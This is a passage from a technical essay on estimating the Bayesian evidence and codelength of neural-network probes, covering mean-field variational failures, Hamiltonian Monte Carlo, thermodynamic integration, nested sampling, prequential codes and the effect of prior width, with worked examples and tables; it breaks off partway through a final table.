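Pruning is a problem with the optimum within the mean-field family. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that in some cases no member of the family is a good approximation. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and any independent Gaussian distribution over the weights. If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, then the output variance at any point on the line closer to the origin than both inputs is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same holds for certain lines that cross a coordinate plane.

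If the data form two clusters and the network is confident at both, it must also be confident in the gap between them. Changing the prior or the optimiser cannot fix this, because the proof uses only the independence of the weights and the form of the network. Sampling from the true posterior gives much higher uncertainty in the gap, so the approximation causes the overconfidence.

The restriction disappears in principle with two hidden layers, where Foong and colleagues prove that some mean-field posterior can match any continuous mean and variance function. In their experiments, training did not find such posteriors, and the networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten between clusters. Even when they started training from a posterior with the right uncertainty, optimising the variational loss removed that uncertainty. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural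 Networks* (2022) reports more encouraging results for deeper networks with 100 units per layer, which showed some extra uncertainty between clusters, though not necessarily as much as sampling does.

These results are about regression, mostly with few input dimensions, so they may not carry over directly to a classifier on a 1,024-dimensional representation. They do show that for an MLP, some of the distance between $q$ and the true posterior can remain however long we train. Correlated weights can also cause this in a linear probe, but there the remaining distance is easy to calculate.

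### Wide probes that return to the prior

The mean-field approximation fails most severely when the hidden layers are very wide. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the width tends to infinity. In the limit, the data have no effect on these predictions, although the true posterior at the same width fits the data.

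In their proof for one hidden layer, Coker and colleagues scale the output of a layer of $M$ units by $1/\sqrt{M}$, as is usual for wide networks, and put a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. The KL divergence is then at least half the sum of the squared means, so a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the total size of the means. The best posterior has such a bound, and it does not grow with $M$, because its KL divergence cannot exceed the improvement in fit that the data allow. If the activation function is odd, meaning that $g(-x) = -g(x)$, the random part of each hidden unit averages to zero and only the means can shift the average prediction. That shift is at most a constant times $\mathrm{KL}/\sqrt{M}$, which goes to zero as $M$ grows.

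Each assumption matters:

- The data set stays fixed while the width grows. For a network with $L$ hidden layers and $N$ labels, the result needs $N^{L+1}/M$ to approach zero.
- The activation function is odd, like tanh, or odd apart from a constant, like the sigmoid. For ReLU, Coker and colleagues construct a data set on which the predictions do not return to the prior.
- Full convergence requires numerical labels with Gaussian noise. For the logistic likelihood used in classification, they prove convergence only for the mean and variance of the network's output.

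They call their bounds too loose for networks of ordinary size, but convergence can begin in smaller networks than the bounds guarantee. With two training points, labelled −1 and +1, the average prediction of a tanh network with over 1,000 units was within about 0.01 of the prior's average of zero. ReLU networks did not always move towards the prior, but on every data set tested they fitted the data less well as their size increased.

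A probe in this condition would have a long code, and a researcher might conclude that the representation lacked the property. Voita and Titov's probes were far from the theorem's regime. They used ReLU, and with one hidden layer of 1,000 units $N^2/M$ is about 900 million. There is better evidence that they avoided this failure in the code length, which stayed at 82 kbits from 50 to 1,000 units, since a failure that depends on width should have lengthened the code. Repeating a variational probe at several widths takes little compute and can check for this failure on any new data set.

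Giving the KL term less weight can stop wide networks from underfitting. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) show in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* that, in very wide two-layer networks, fit and KL divergence balance only if the KL term is rescaled according to the ratio of observations to neurons. The rescaled loss is no longer the codelength under the original prior. A researcher can still train with it, as long as the reported codelength is computed from the resulting $q$ with the KL term at full weight, because any $q$ gives a valid code.

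Weight noise may also affect which functions a variational probe learns. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, argue that mean-field networks are less likely than ordinary ones to learn interactions that require many inputs to be present together. They stress that this is a tendency and not a limit on capacity, since a network can reduce its weight noise if the task requires it. In a probe, reducing the noise increases the KL divergence, so the added complexity is penalized, as it should be.

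### Newer variational codes

Louizos and colleagues avoided the spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a broad distribution, because exact inference would require searching every combination of zero and non-zero weights. Saha, Liu and Liang (2024), in *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks*, combine this prior with variational training to obtain a probability that each unit belongs in the network. They report that networks pruned using these probabilities generalised better in all their experiments. A probe's complexity could then be measured as an expected number of units, without choosing a threshold by eye, though overpruning could bias these probabilities too.

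Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, use the variational code to try to determine which of two variables causes the other, but do not make the posterior more accurate. Their method relies on the principle that describing the cause and then the effect given the cause should take fewer bits than the reverse. They compute the codelength for each direction with a Bayesian neural network, and the method outperformed earlier ones on most of their benchmarks. They chose the variational code over the online one because it makes the model's complexity explicit and does not depend on the order of the data. Like probing, the method compares two upper bounds, so a looser bound in one direction could reverse the answer.

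## Sampling and sequential prediction as checks on the approximations

The Laplace approximation can overestimate or underestimate an MLP probe's evidence, and a variational code is too long by an unknown amount. Monte Carlo methods and the prequential code, which the previous section called the online code, can expose these errors because neither assumes a shape for the posterior. Monte Carlo methods draw weights at random, and some estimate the evidence itself. The prequential code requires only ordinary trained probes.

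### Drawing weights from the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape of height

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

The low ground consists of weights with high posterior probability. One iteration works as follows:

1. Give every weight a random momentum from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the particle's motion in many small "leapfrog" steps. Each one updates the momenta by half a step using the gradient of $U$, moves the weights, and updates the momenta by another half step.
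3. Compute the total energy $E = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$ at the start and at the end, where $m$ is the momentum. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise keep the old weights and count them again.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so the sampler would accept every move. The third step corrects for the errors introduced by simulating in finite steps. Each leapfrog step needs the gradient over all the labels, so it takes as much computation as a full pass through the training data.

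The acceptance rule depends only on a difference in $U$. As *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out, rules of this kind need only ratios of posterior densities, so the evidence cancels. HMC can therefore sample without knowing the evidence, but for the same reason it does not report it. *CERIDWEN* (2026), which describes software for inferring stellar populations, gives the lack of an evidence estimate as a drawback of the No-U-Turn Sampler, a popular version of HMC.

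### Why posterior samples are not enough

The posterior average of the inverse likelihood is exactly $1/p(\mathcal{D})$, so the evidence can be estimated by averaging the inverse likelihoods of posterior samples and inverting the result. Llorente and colleagues note that this harmonic mean estimator converges to the right value, but that its variance is often high and can be infinite.

The estimate's variance is infinite in the one-weight example with 100 labels. Far from the peak, the squared inverse likelihood grows as $e^{nw^2}$ while the posterior density falls only as $e^{-(n+1)w^2/2}$, so the variance is finite only if $n$ is below 1. The estimate depends on values of the weight far from the peak, which the sampler almost never draws.

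Drawing weights from the prior and averaging their likelihoods gives an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood, but most draws miss the region where the likelihood is high. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 650 draws in the one-weight example and about 50 billion with ten independent weights of this kind.

### Moving from the prior to the posterior in stages

The methods that work better use a series of distributions between the two:

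$$p_\beta(w) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^\beta\, p(w)$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the prior and at $\beta = 1$ the posterior. Differentiating the log of the normalising constant with respect to $\beta$ gives the average log likelihood under $p_\beta$, which leads to the identity behind thermodynamic integration:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_{p_\beta}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big]\, d\beta$$

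A researcher runs HMC at several values of $\beta$, averages the log likelihood at each, and integrates the averages over $\beta$. *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) cites empirical comparisons that rank this method among the most promising ways to estimate the evidence.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of $\beta$ values, which *Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration* (2026) calls the $\beta$ schedule. In the one-weight example, the average log likelihood relative to $w = 0$ is −50 nats under the prior, reaches zero at about $\beta = 0.1$ and ends at 4.00 nats at $\beta = 1$. The exact area under this curve is 2.15 nats. Joining eleven evenly spaced points with straight lines gives only 0.40 nats, because the curve rises steeply at the start. Placing the points at the fifth powers of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 puts more of them near zero and gives 1.98 nats.

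Thermodynamic integration also accounts for the equivalent peaks that the Laplace approximation misses. The likelihood is the same at each, so a chain that stays near one still gives the right average log likelihood. Peaks for different functions remain a problem, because a chain may sample them in the wrong proportions.

Annealed importance sampling uses the same intermediate distributions but follows individual draws. Each run starts with weights drawn from the prior and a score of 1. It raises $\beta$ a little, multiplies the score by $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^{\Delta\beta}$, moves the weights with HMC, and repeats until $\beta = 1$. The average score over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the evidence, even if the HMC moves are too short to reach equilibrium.

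An unbiased, non-negative estimate of the evidence is rarely far too high, but it can easily be far too low. The probability that it exceeds the true evidence by more than 5 nats is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7 per cent. The method is therefore a one-sided check. If it gives 200 nats more than a variational or Laplace estimate, that estimate is almost certainly too low, but if it gives less, the check does not show whether that estimate is accurate.

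Sequential Monte Carlo runs many such draws together, discarding those with low scores and duplicating those with high ones. *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) chooses each increase in $\beta$ during the run rather than in advance, so that the effective number of draws never falls below half the actual number.

### Nested sampling

Nested sampling turns the evidence into an integral over one variable. Let $X$ be the share of the prior whose likelihood exceeds some threshold, and let $\mathcal{L}(X)$ be that threshold. Then, as *SunBURST* (2026) writes it,

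$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \int_0^1 \mathcal{L}(X)\, dX$$

The algorithm starts with a set of "live points" drawn from the prior. It removes the point with the lowest likelihood, records that likelihood, and draws a replacement from the part of the prior where the likelihood is higher. With 1,000 live points, each replacement shrinks the remaining prior mass by about 0.1 per cent. The run can stop when the live points account for a negligible share of the evidence. *CERIDWEN* sets this threshold at 0.7 per cent.

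In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Yallup, Handley and colleagues applied the method to a network with two hidden units and nine parameters. The network's task was noisy exclusive-or, with 220 points around the corners of a square and the same label at opposite corners. An MLP probe needs to calculate exclusive-or to get an Othello disc's colour from its owner and the player to move. They found 14 prominent posterior peaks. After they restricted the prior to exclude equivalent arrangements of the weights, two peaks remained, which corresponded to different functions.

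The peak that best fitted the training data generalised worse than both peaks combined and weighted by their evidence. So even a minimal MLP can have a posterior that no single Gaussian describes, for reasons other than symmetry. Yallup and colleagues also argue that HMC chains started from different points would not weight the two peaks correctly, because the share of chains that end up in a peak need not match its share of the posterior mass.

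### Which methods can handle a typical probe

The probe from the discussion of learning coefficients has 77,800 weights, with 768 inputs (the width of a small BERT model's representations), 100 hidden units and 10 classes.

Nested sampling is infeasible in 77,800 dimensions. Yallup and colleagues put its usual limit at around 1,000 parameters, while *SunBURST*, which proposes a rival method, describes the computation as prohibitive beyond 50 to 100. The number of live-point replacements is roughly the number of live points times the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. If that divergence were 5,000 nats, 1,000 live points would require five million replacements, each a search through all 77,800 dimensions for a point above the likelihood threshold. *SunBURST* also states that the number of live points should grow with the dimension.

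HMC is realistic at this size. One gradient over 10,000 labels takes about five billion arithmetic operations, or half a millisecond on a processor that sustains $10^{13}$ a second. At 10,000 leapfrog steps per sample, thermodynamic integration with 30 values of $\beta$ and 100 samples at each would take about four hours. This estimate is rough because we can't know beforehand how many steps a given probe needs. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields, 2025) uses low-compute variational inference to speed up full-batch HMC and reports that it then works for networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters.

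By the same arithmetic, a single sample would take over three hours in a larger probing experiment such as Voita and Titov's, with two million weights and 950,000 labels. A researcher could instead check the approximations on a smaller probe and a subset of the labels, then use one that passes for the full experiment. Nested sampling would require a very small probe, such as one with 50 inputs, 10 hidden units and 3 classes, which has 530 weights.

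### A reference posterior from 512 processors

The most thorough use of HMC on neural networks is by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They sampled the weights of a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and of a recurrent text classifier on IMDB film reviews. They wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and did not propose HMC as a practical method.

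They recommend a trajectory of length $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the prior's standard deviation, because this would produce independent samples if the posterior were as simple as a Gaussian prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and steps of $10^{-5}$, each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU processors. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240, which required over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training.

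Izmailov and colleagues then compared other methods with this reference on the CIFAR-10 test images. In the table, agreement is the share of images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average distance between their predicted probabilities. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, % | Agreement, % | Total variation |
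|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational posterior | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| One trained network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |

The mean-field posterior's predictions were closer to HMC's than a single network's were, but further away than those of an ensemble not designed to approximate a posterior. This supports the theoretical doubts about mean-field posteriors in networks of realistic size. The study did not estimate the evidence, so it does not show how many bits too long the mean-field codes are.

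Predictions barely depended on the type of prior. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6 per cent with a Gaussian prior, 86.3 with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9 with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Changing the width of a Gaussian prior also had little effect over a wide range, though very narrow priors reduced performance. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture does more than the prior over weights to determine which functions are probable. They based these comparisons on single short chains of 40 or 80 samples. The evidence can fall steadily as the prior widens, even when the predictions stay the same.

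For most weights, the posterior was about as wide as the prior, so ignoring correlations, these weights add almost nothing to the KL divergence. This is direct evidence that counting weights overstates how much a network has learned from its labels.

Earlier work had found that Bayesian networks predicted well only with a "cold" posterior, one artificially sharpened around its peaks. The evidence is the normalizing constant of the unsharpened posterior, so it would be less relevant if that posterior predicted badly. Izmailov and colleagues found that the unsharpened posterior predicted well. They traced most of the cold posterior's advantage in the earlier work to data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images), which probes rarely use.

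Even this much computation cannot guarantee convergence. A standard diagnostic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, indicated good mixing for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB. For some individual weights, however, the chains clearly sampled different distributions. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that most of the posterior mass could lie in regions that no chain reached.

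### Cheaper samplers

Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that once each chain starts from a trained network, sampling takes roughly as long as the training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes one such sampler. It uses a fixed number of gradient evaluations, so a researcher knows beforehand how much computation it will need, and it was faster and more accurate than an alternative based on the No-U-Turn Sampler.

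Sommer and Rügamer collect results for networks far larger than any probe. Sampling the 11.2 million weights of a ResNet-18 image classifier gave CIFAR-10 test labels an average log probability of −0.26 nats, compared with −0.30 for an ensemble. Sampling 218 million of the 8 billion weights of a Llama 3 language model raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but it also raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40.

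These results make sampled predictions practical for almost any probe, but they help less with estimating the evidence. Chains started from trained networks explore the neighbourhoods of good solutions, whereas the evidence depends on how much of the prior those neighbourhoods occupy. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in such networks, and they defend sampling as a better approximation rather than an exact method. *From Global to Local* (2025) recommends judging samplers only by how well they describe the posterior locally, and tests five of them on models with up to about 100 million parameters. Local samples help estimate the local learning coefficient, but they do not measure the prior volume of other solutions.

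Sequential Monte Carlo yields an evidence estimate, but *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it can still require too much computation to be practical for large networks, partly because it evaluates the full data set at every step. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) reduces the computation needed for the moves by estimating gradients from small batches. Using batches for the scores as well would bias the evidence, because exponentiating a noisy log likelihood inflates its average. Cosmologists routinely compare models by their evidence, but *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) still describes estimating it for very high-dimensional models as challenging.

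### The prequential code

The prequential code follows the sequential form of the evidence but avoids the integral over weights by using an ordinary trained probe for each prediction. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, describes the procedure. The sender and receiver both have the representations and agree on an architecture, a training procedure, a random seed and block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.

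1. The sender encodes the first $t_1$ labels with equal probability for each of the $K$ classes, which takes $t_1 \log_2 K$ bits.
2. Both sides train a probe from scratch on the labels sent so far. The shared seed ensures that they obtain the same probe.
3. The sender encodes the next block with this probe's predictions, and the receiver decodes it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last block.

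With $\hat{w}_s$ for the weights learned from the first $t_s$ labels, the total is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i, \hat{w}_s)$$

For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, Blier and Ollivier placed the boundaries at 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768. The first block takes 27 bits. The 13 training sets contain 65,528 examples in total, so the procedure takes little more computation than training once on the full data.

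Prequential coding gives a measure of complexity even though the sender never transmits any weights. Blier and Ollivier subtract the final network's loss on all the labels from the prequential codelength and interpret the difference as the information about the labels contained in the network's parameters. For a probe, this is the number of bits it had to learn. The measure can be misleading if the final probe overfits, because its loss is close to zero and nearly the whole codelength counts as complexity.

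Blier and Ollivier also prove a result that can reveal mistakes in calculating any codelength of this kind. If the labels are independent and uniformly random, then with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\delta}$ no code can save more than $\delta + 1$ bits. A codelength for such labels well below $n \log_2 K$ therefore means the calculation is wrong, for example because labels leaked into the training sets of earlier blocks. The result does not apply to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where a code can save bits whenever a word recurs.

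### Ordinary training as an unstated prior

The prequential codelength equals the negative log evidence only if each prediction averages over the posterior given all earlier labels. The usual procedure instead predicts with one set of weights and does not update them within a block.

The one-weight example shows how much each difference adds to the code length. Suppose the feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, there are 128 labels and the true weight comes from the prior. The exact Bayesian code is then 2.43 nats longer on average than the code of a sender who knows the true weight. Refitting the weight by least squares after every label raises this excess to 3.21 nats, because the code ignores the uncertainty in each estimate. Refitting only after 1, 2, 4, 8 labels and so on raises it to 4.00 nats, because every block adds half a nat whatever its size.

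After eight labels, a huge range of MLP weights fits all of them perfectly. A Bayesian probe averages the predictions of these different weight settings, weighting each by its prior times its likelihood. A trained probe uses only the solution the optimiser reached, which depends on the initial weights, the learning rate and the stopping rule. Together, these choices act as an implicit prior. It need not correspond to any distribution over weights, because the prequential total can depend on the order of the labels, unlike the evidence.

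The prequential code remains valid because its probabilities for all possible labellings still add up to one. But unlike the variational code, it can be shorter than the codelength from the exact evidence if training favours the right functions more strongly than the stated prior does. A disagreement between the two codes therefore does not by itself show that the variational posterior is poor.

### Codelengths for image labels

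Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on two image datasets. The figures are in kilobits, and the uniform code gives every class equal probability.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Weights sent at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The prequential code was less than a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training minimises codelength directly and the prequential networks were trained only to classify images.

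However, the two rows describe different networks, because Blier and Ollivier chose the best network for each code. The variational code worked best with small networks, which reached a test accuracy of 66.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The prequential code used a deep convolutional network that reached 93.3 per cent with the help of dropout, batch normalisation and data augmentation. The comparison shows how short each code can get in practice, but it does not isolate the error of the variational approximation.

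They suggest three possible causes for the gap: the optimiser may not have found the best variational posterior, even the best one may be far from the true posterior, or the exact Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the prior is the cause, since Gaussian priors of various widths gave similar results. But all the priors they mention were Gaussian or closely related to Gaussians, and none represents the advantages that augmentation and convolution gave the deeper network. The third explanation is therefore more plausible than they suggest. In Voita and Titov's probing experiments, where both codes used small MLPs, the variational code was slightly shorter than the online one.

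The prequential code has its own weakness, which Blier and Ollivier call the catch-up phenomenon. A large network overfits the first small blocks and makes confident but wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, their best network predicted new labels better than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but needed 5,000 to make up for its earlier losses. Choosing the best of several models for each block, and including that choice in the code, cut the total code length from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Using one architecture and choosing only the number of training epochs for each block reduced it almost as much, to 34.9 kilobits.

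Probing data sets often have only a few thousand labels, so these early losses could decide a comparison between a linear probe and an MLP. An MLP that overfits its first blocks would get a longer code even if the property requires a hidden layer. Choosing the number of epochs for each block remedies this and reduces the stopping rule's effect on the representation's score. With ten options, encoding the choice adds only about 3.3 bits per block.

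## How the choice of prior changes the measured complexity

The Laplace approximation, variational training and thermodynamic integration all estimate the evidence under a stated prior. Even an exact calculation would require choosing a prior, and that choice can change a probe's codelength by thousands of bits. It can also reverse the ranking of two probes while barely changing their predictions.

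### One weight at four prior widths

The one-weight example shows the effect of changing only the width $t$ of the Gaussian prior. As before, there are 100 labels, and the least-squares estimate of the extra weight is 0.3, three standard errors from zero. The evidence ratio is the probability of the labels under the model with the extra weight divided by their probability under the model without it.

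| Prior width $t$ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Log evidence ratio, nats | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.270 | 0.095 | 2.90 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.100 | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.100 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.100 | −2.41 | 0.09 |

From $t = 1$ upwards the posterior hardly changes, so the probe makes almost the same predictions in the last three rows. But the weight makes the labels 8.6 times as probable at $t = 1$ and one eleventh as probable at $t = 100$.

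The difference comes from the Occam factor, which is roughly the posterior's width divided by the prior's width. The posterior's width is about 0.1 in every row, so a prior ten times as wide makes the factor ten times smaller. Once the prior is wide, doubling its width adds almost exactly one bit to the codelength for each weight that the labels determine well. If an MLP has 1,000 more such weights than a linear probe, widening the prior tenfold shifts the comparison by about 3,300 bits in favour of the linear probe.

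A prior can also be too narrow. At $t = 0.03$, the estimate lies ten prior standard deviations from zero, and the evidence ratio is only 1.4. According to Llorente and colleagues, the evidence can take any value between the smallest and the largest likelihood, depending on the prior. A prior concentrated entirely at 0.3 would reach the upper limit, with a ratio of 90 and no complexity penalty.

### Why a diffuse prior favours the simpler probe

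Harold Jeffreys had already pointed out this effect in 1939, and it became widely known in the 1950s. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, recounts how Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 that an estimate many standard errors from zero can still favour the hypothesis of exactly zero, if the sample is large enough. Maurice Bartlett quickly replied that Lindley had left out the width of the prior. With the width included, the evidence for leaving the weight out, relative to including it, is proportional to

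$$\frac{t}{s}\, e^{-z^2/2}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the estimate and $z$ is its distance from zero in standard errors.

Lindley's version holds $z$ fixed and adds data, which shrinks $s$, while Bartlett's point concerns $t$. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that the two are mathematically equivalent. In the one-weight formula, $n$ and $t$ appear only as the product $nt^2$.

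The wider the prior, the stronger the effect must be before the evidence favours including the weight. The threshold is 2.2 standard errors at $t = 1$, 3.0 at $t = 10$ and 3.7 at $t = 100$. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) explains that in the limit of an infinitely wide prior, the evidence favours the simpler model regardless of the data.

A researcher who chooses a very wide prior to stay neutral therefore tilts the comparison towards the linear probe. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) calls it a common fallacy that a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge. With $t = 100$, the prior probability that the weight lies between −1 and 1 is only 0.8 per cent, which is a strong assumption that the weight is large.

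### What more labels settle

In ordinary estimation, enough data makes the prior irrelevant, but the prior still affects the log evidence. Suppose the estimate stays at 0.3 while the number of labels grows from 100 to 100,000. With 100,000 labels, the posterior means at $t = 1$ and $t = 100$ differ by about 0.000003, and both posteriors have a standard deviation of 0.0032. But the gap between the two log evidences is 4.61 nats, or $\ln 100$, compared with 4.56 nats at 100 labels.

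For a regular model with $k$ weights and many labels, the Laplace approximation shows where this gap comes from:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat{w}) - \frac{k}{2}\ln n + \log p(\hat{w}) + C$$

The prior affects the measured complexity through its density at the estimate, $p(\hat{w})$. That term approaches a constant as $n$ grows. The other constant, $C$, depends on the average curvature per label.

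More labels can still settle whether to include a particular weight. With 100,000 labels, the weight improves the fit by 4,500 nats, so a gap of 4.61 nats no longer affects the decision. More labels settle the codelength less fully, because in a flexible probe they also determine weights that fewer labels left uncertain, and each of those weights makes the codelength depend further on the prior.

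### The prior hidden in BIC

Using BIC amounts to assuming a particular prior, even though its formula contains none. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes BIC as an easy approximation that does not require evaluating prior distributions.

CBMS's lecture slides *Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity* (2012) show that the factor BIC drops is exactly 1 if the prior is a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate and carries as much information as a single observation. Statisticians call this the unit information prior. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) derives BIC similarly, by setting the width of the prior to match the information in one data point.

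In the one-weight example, the unit information prior has a width of 1, which is why BIC came so close to the exact result at $t = 1$. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from that prior's being centred on 0.3 instead of zero. At $t = 100$, BIC would be wrong by 4.6 nats.

*Bayesian model selection and averaging* describes this width as a common default and says that results are typically fairly robust near it. This holds for one weight, where the evidence ratio falls from 14.8 to 4.4 as $t$ increases from 0.5 to 2 but favours the weight throughout. In a probe with 1,000 such weights, though, the same change would lengthen the code by about 1,700 bits.

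### The units of the activations

Widening the prior has the same effect as enlarging the activations. If the feature is multiplied by ten, a weight of 0.03 makes the same predictions as a weight of 0.3 did before. A prior with $t = 1$ is then ten times wider relative to the weight, so the evidence ratio falls from 8.6 to 0.90, as it did at $t = 10$. The feature still contains the same information, but the evidence no longer favours using it.

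Activations often differ in size between layers and between models. Suppose a researcher applies one fixed, fairly wide prior to two layers from which a property is equally easy to extract, and the second layer's activations are ten times larger. The second layer's code will be about 3.3 bits longer for every well-determined weight. In a plot of codelength against depth, the property would then appear to become harder to extract, even though only the size of the activations has changed. If the prior is too narrow, larger activations shorten the code instead.

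BIC does not have this weakness, because changing a feature's units does not change the best fit or the number of weights or labels. The unit information prior also narrows automatically as the feature's values get larger.

### Rotating and stretching the representation

The same reasoning applies to any linear change of coordinates. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix and let the new representation be $h' = Ah$. A linear probe with weights $w'$ on the new coordinates makes the same predictions as one with weights $w = A^\top w'$ on the old ones. The prior $w' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, t^2 I)$ is therefore equivalent to

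$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; t^2 A^\top A\big)$$

For a rotation, $A^\top A = I$, so the prior and the evidence do not change. If $A$ stretches some directions more than others, the prior on $w$ becomes wider in those directions. The same holds for the first layer of an MLP probe, because it is also a linear map of the representation.

Stretching an activation can change the log evidence even when the probe does not need that activation. In the one-weight setting, if the least-squares estimate of an activation's weight is exactly zero, including the activation lowers the log evidence by 2.31 nats at $t = 1$, and by 4.61 nats after the researcher multiplies the activation by ten.

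A network's coordinates are partly arbitrary too. Where activations pass directly into a linear layer, multiplying them by an invertible matrix $A$ and that layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Two networks that behave identically on every input can therefore have different codelengths for the same property.

Some of this dependence may be desirable. Later layers may have trouble using a direction along which activations barely vary, and an isotropic prior penalises a probe for relying on such a direction. Dependence on the overall scale is harder to defend, because most current language models normalise activations before each block of computation.

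### What weight priors imply about functions

A prior over weights is also a prior over the functions a probe can compute, and the same Gaussian implies different functions in different architectures. Consider a probe with $M$ ReLU units, no biases and a single output:

$$f(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j\, g(u_j \cdot h)$$

If the incoming weights have prior variance $\sigma_u^2$ and the outgoing ones $\sigma_v^2$, the output has mean zero and variance

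$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} M \sigma_v^2 \sigma_u^2 \lVert h \rVert^2$$

With 512 activations of mean square 1 and a standard Gaussian prior on every weight, the standard deviation of the output is 23 for a linear probe, 113 for an MLP with 50 hidden units, and 506 for one with 1,000. For binary labels the output is a log-odds, so nearly every probe drawn from these priors is extremely confident. A randomly drawn probe with 100 hidden units loses about 64 nats per label on average, whereas assigning both labels equal probability loses 0.69. Under this prior, comparing hidden layers of different sizes also means comparing different levels of initial confidence.

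The usual remedy is to make the outgoing variance proportional to $1/M$, which keeps the output variance the same at every width. Neal showed that as such a network gets wider, its outputs on any set of representations become jointly Gaussian. This follows from the central limit theorem, because each output is a sum of many small independent terms. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process. Mathematicians extended the result to deep networks two decades later, according to *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025).

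For ReLU units with $\sigma_v^2 = \sigma^2/M$, the covariance between the outputs for two representations at an angle $\theta$ is

$$k(h,h') = \frac{\sigma^2 \sigma_u^2}{2\pi}\, \lVert h \rVert\, \lVert h' \rVert\, \big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

Beyond some width, adding hidden units barely changes the prior over functions, so it barely changes the exact evidence. This is why Neal argues that a Bayesian need not limit a network's size to suit the amount of data.

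The Othello example shows how the activation function and depth affect the prior. Suppose the representation consists only of $a$, the disc's owner relative to the player to move, and $p$, the colour to move, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of the four combinations is the sum of a constant, a term in $a$, a term in $p$, and a multiple of the product $ap$, which is the disc's colour. For wide probes without biases, the prior variance divides as follows:

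| Probe | Constant | Terms in $a$ and $p$ | Product $ap$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One tanh layer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
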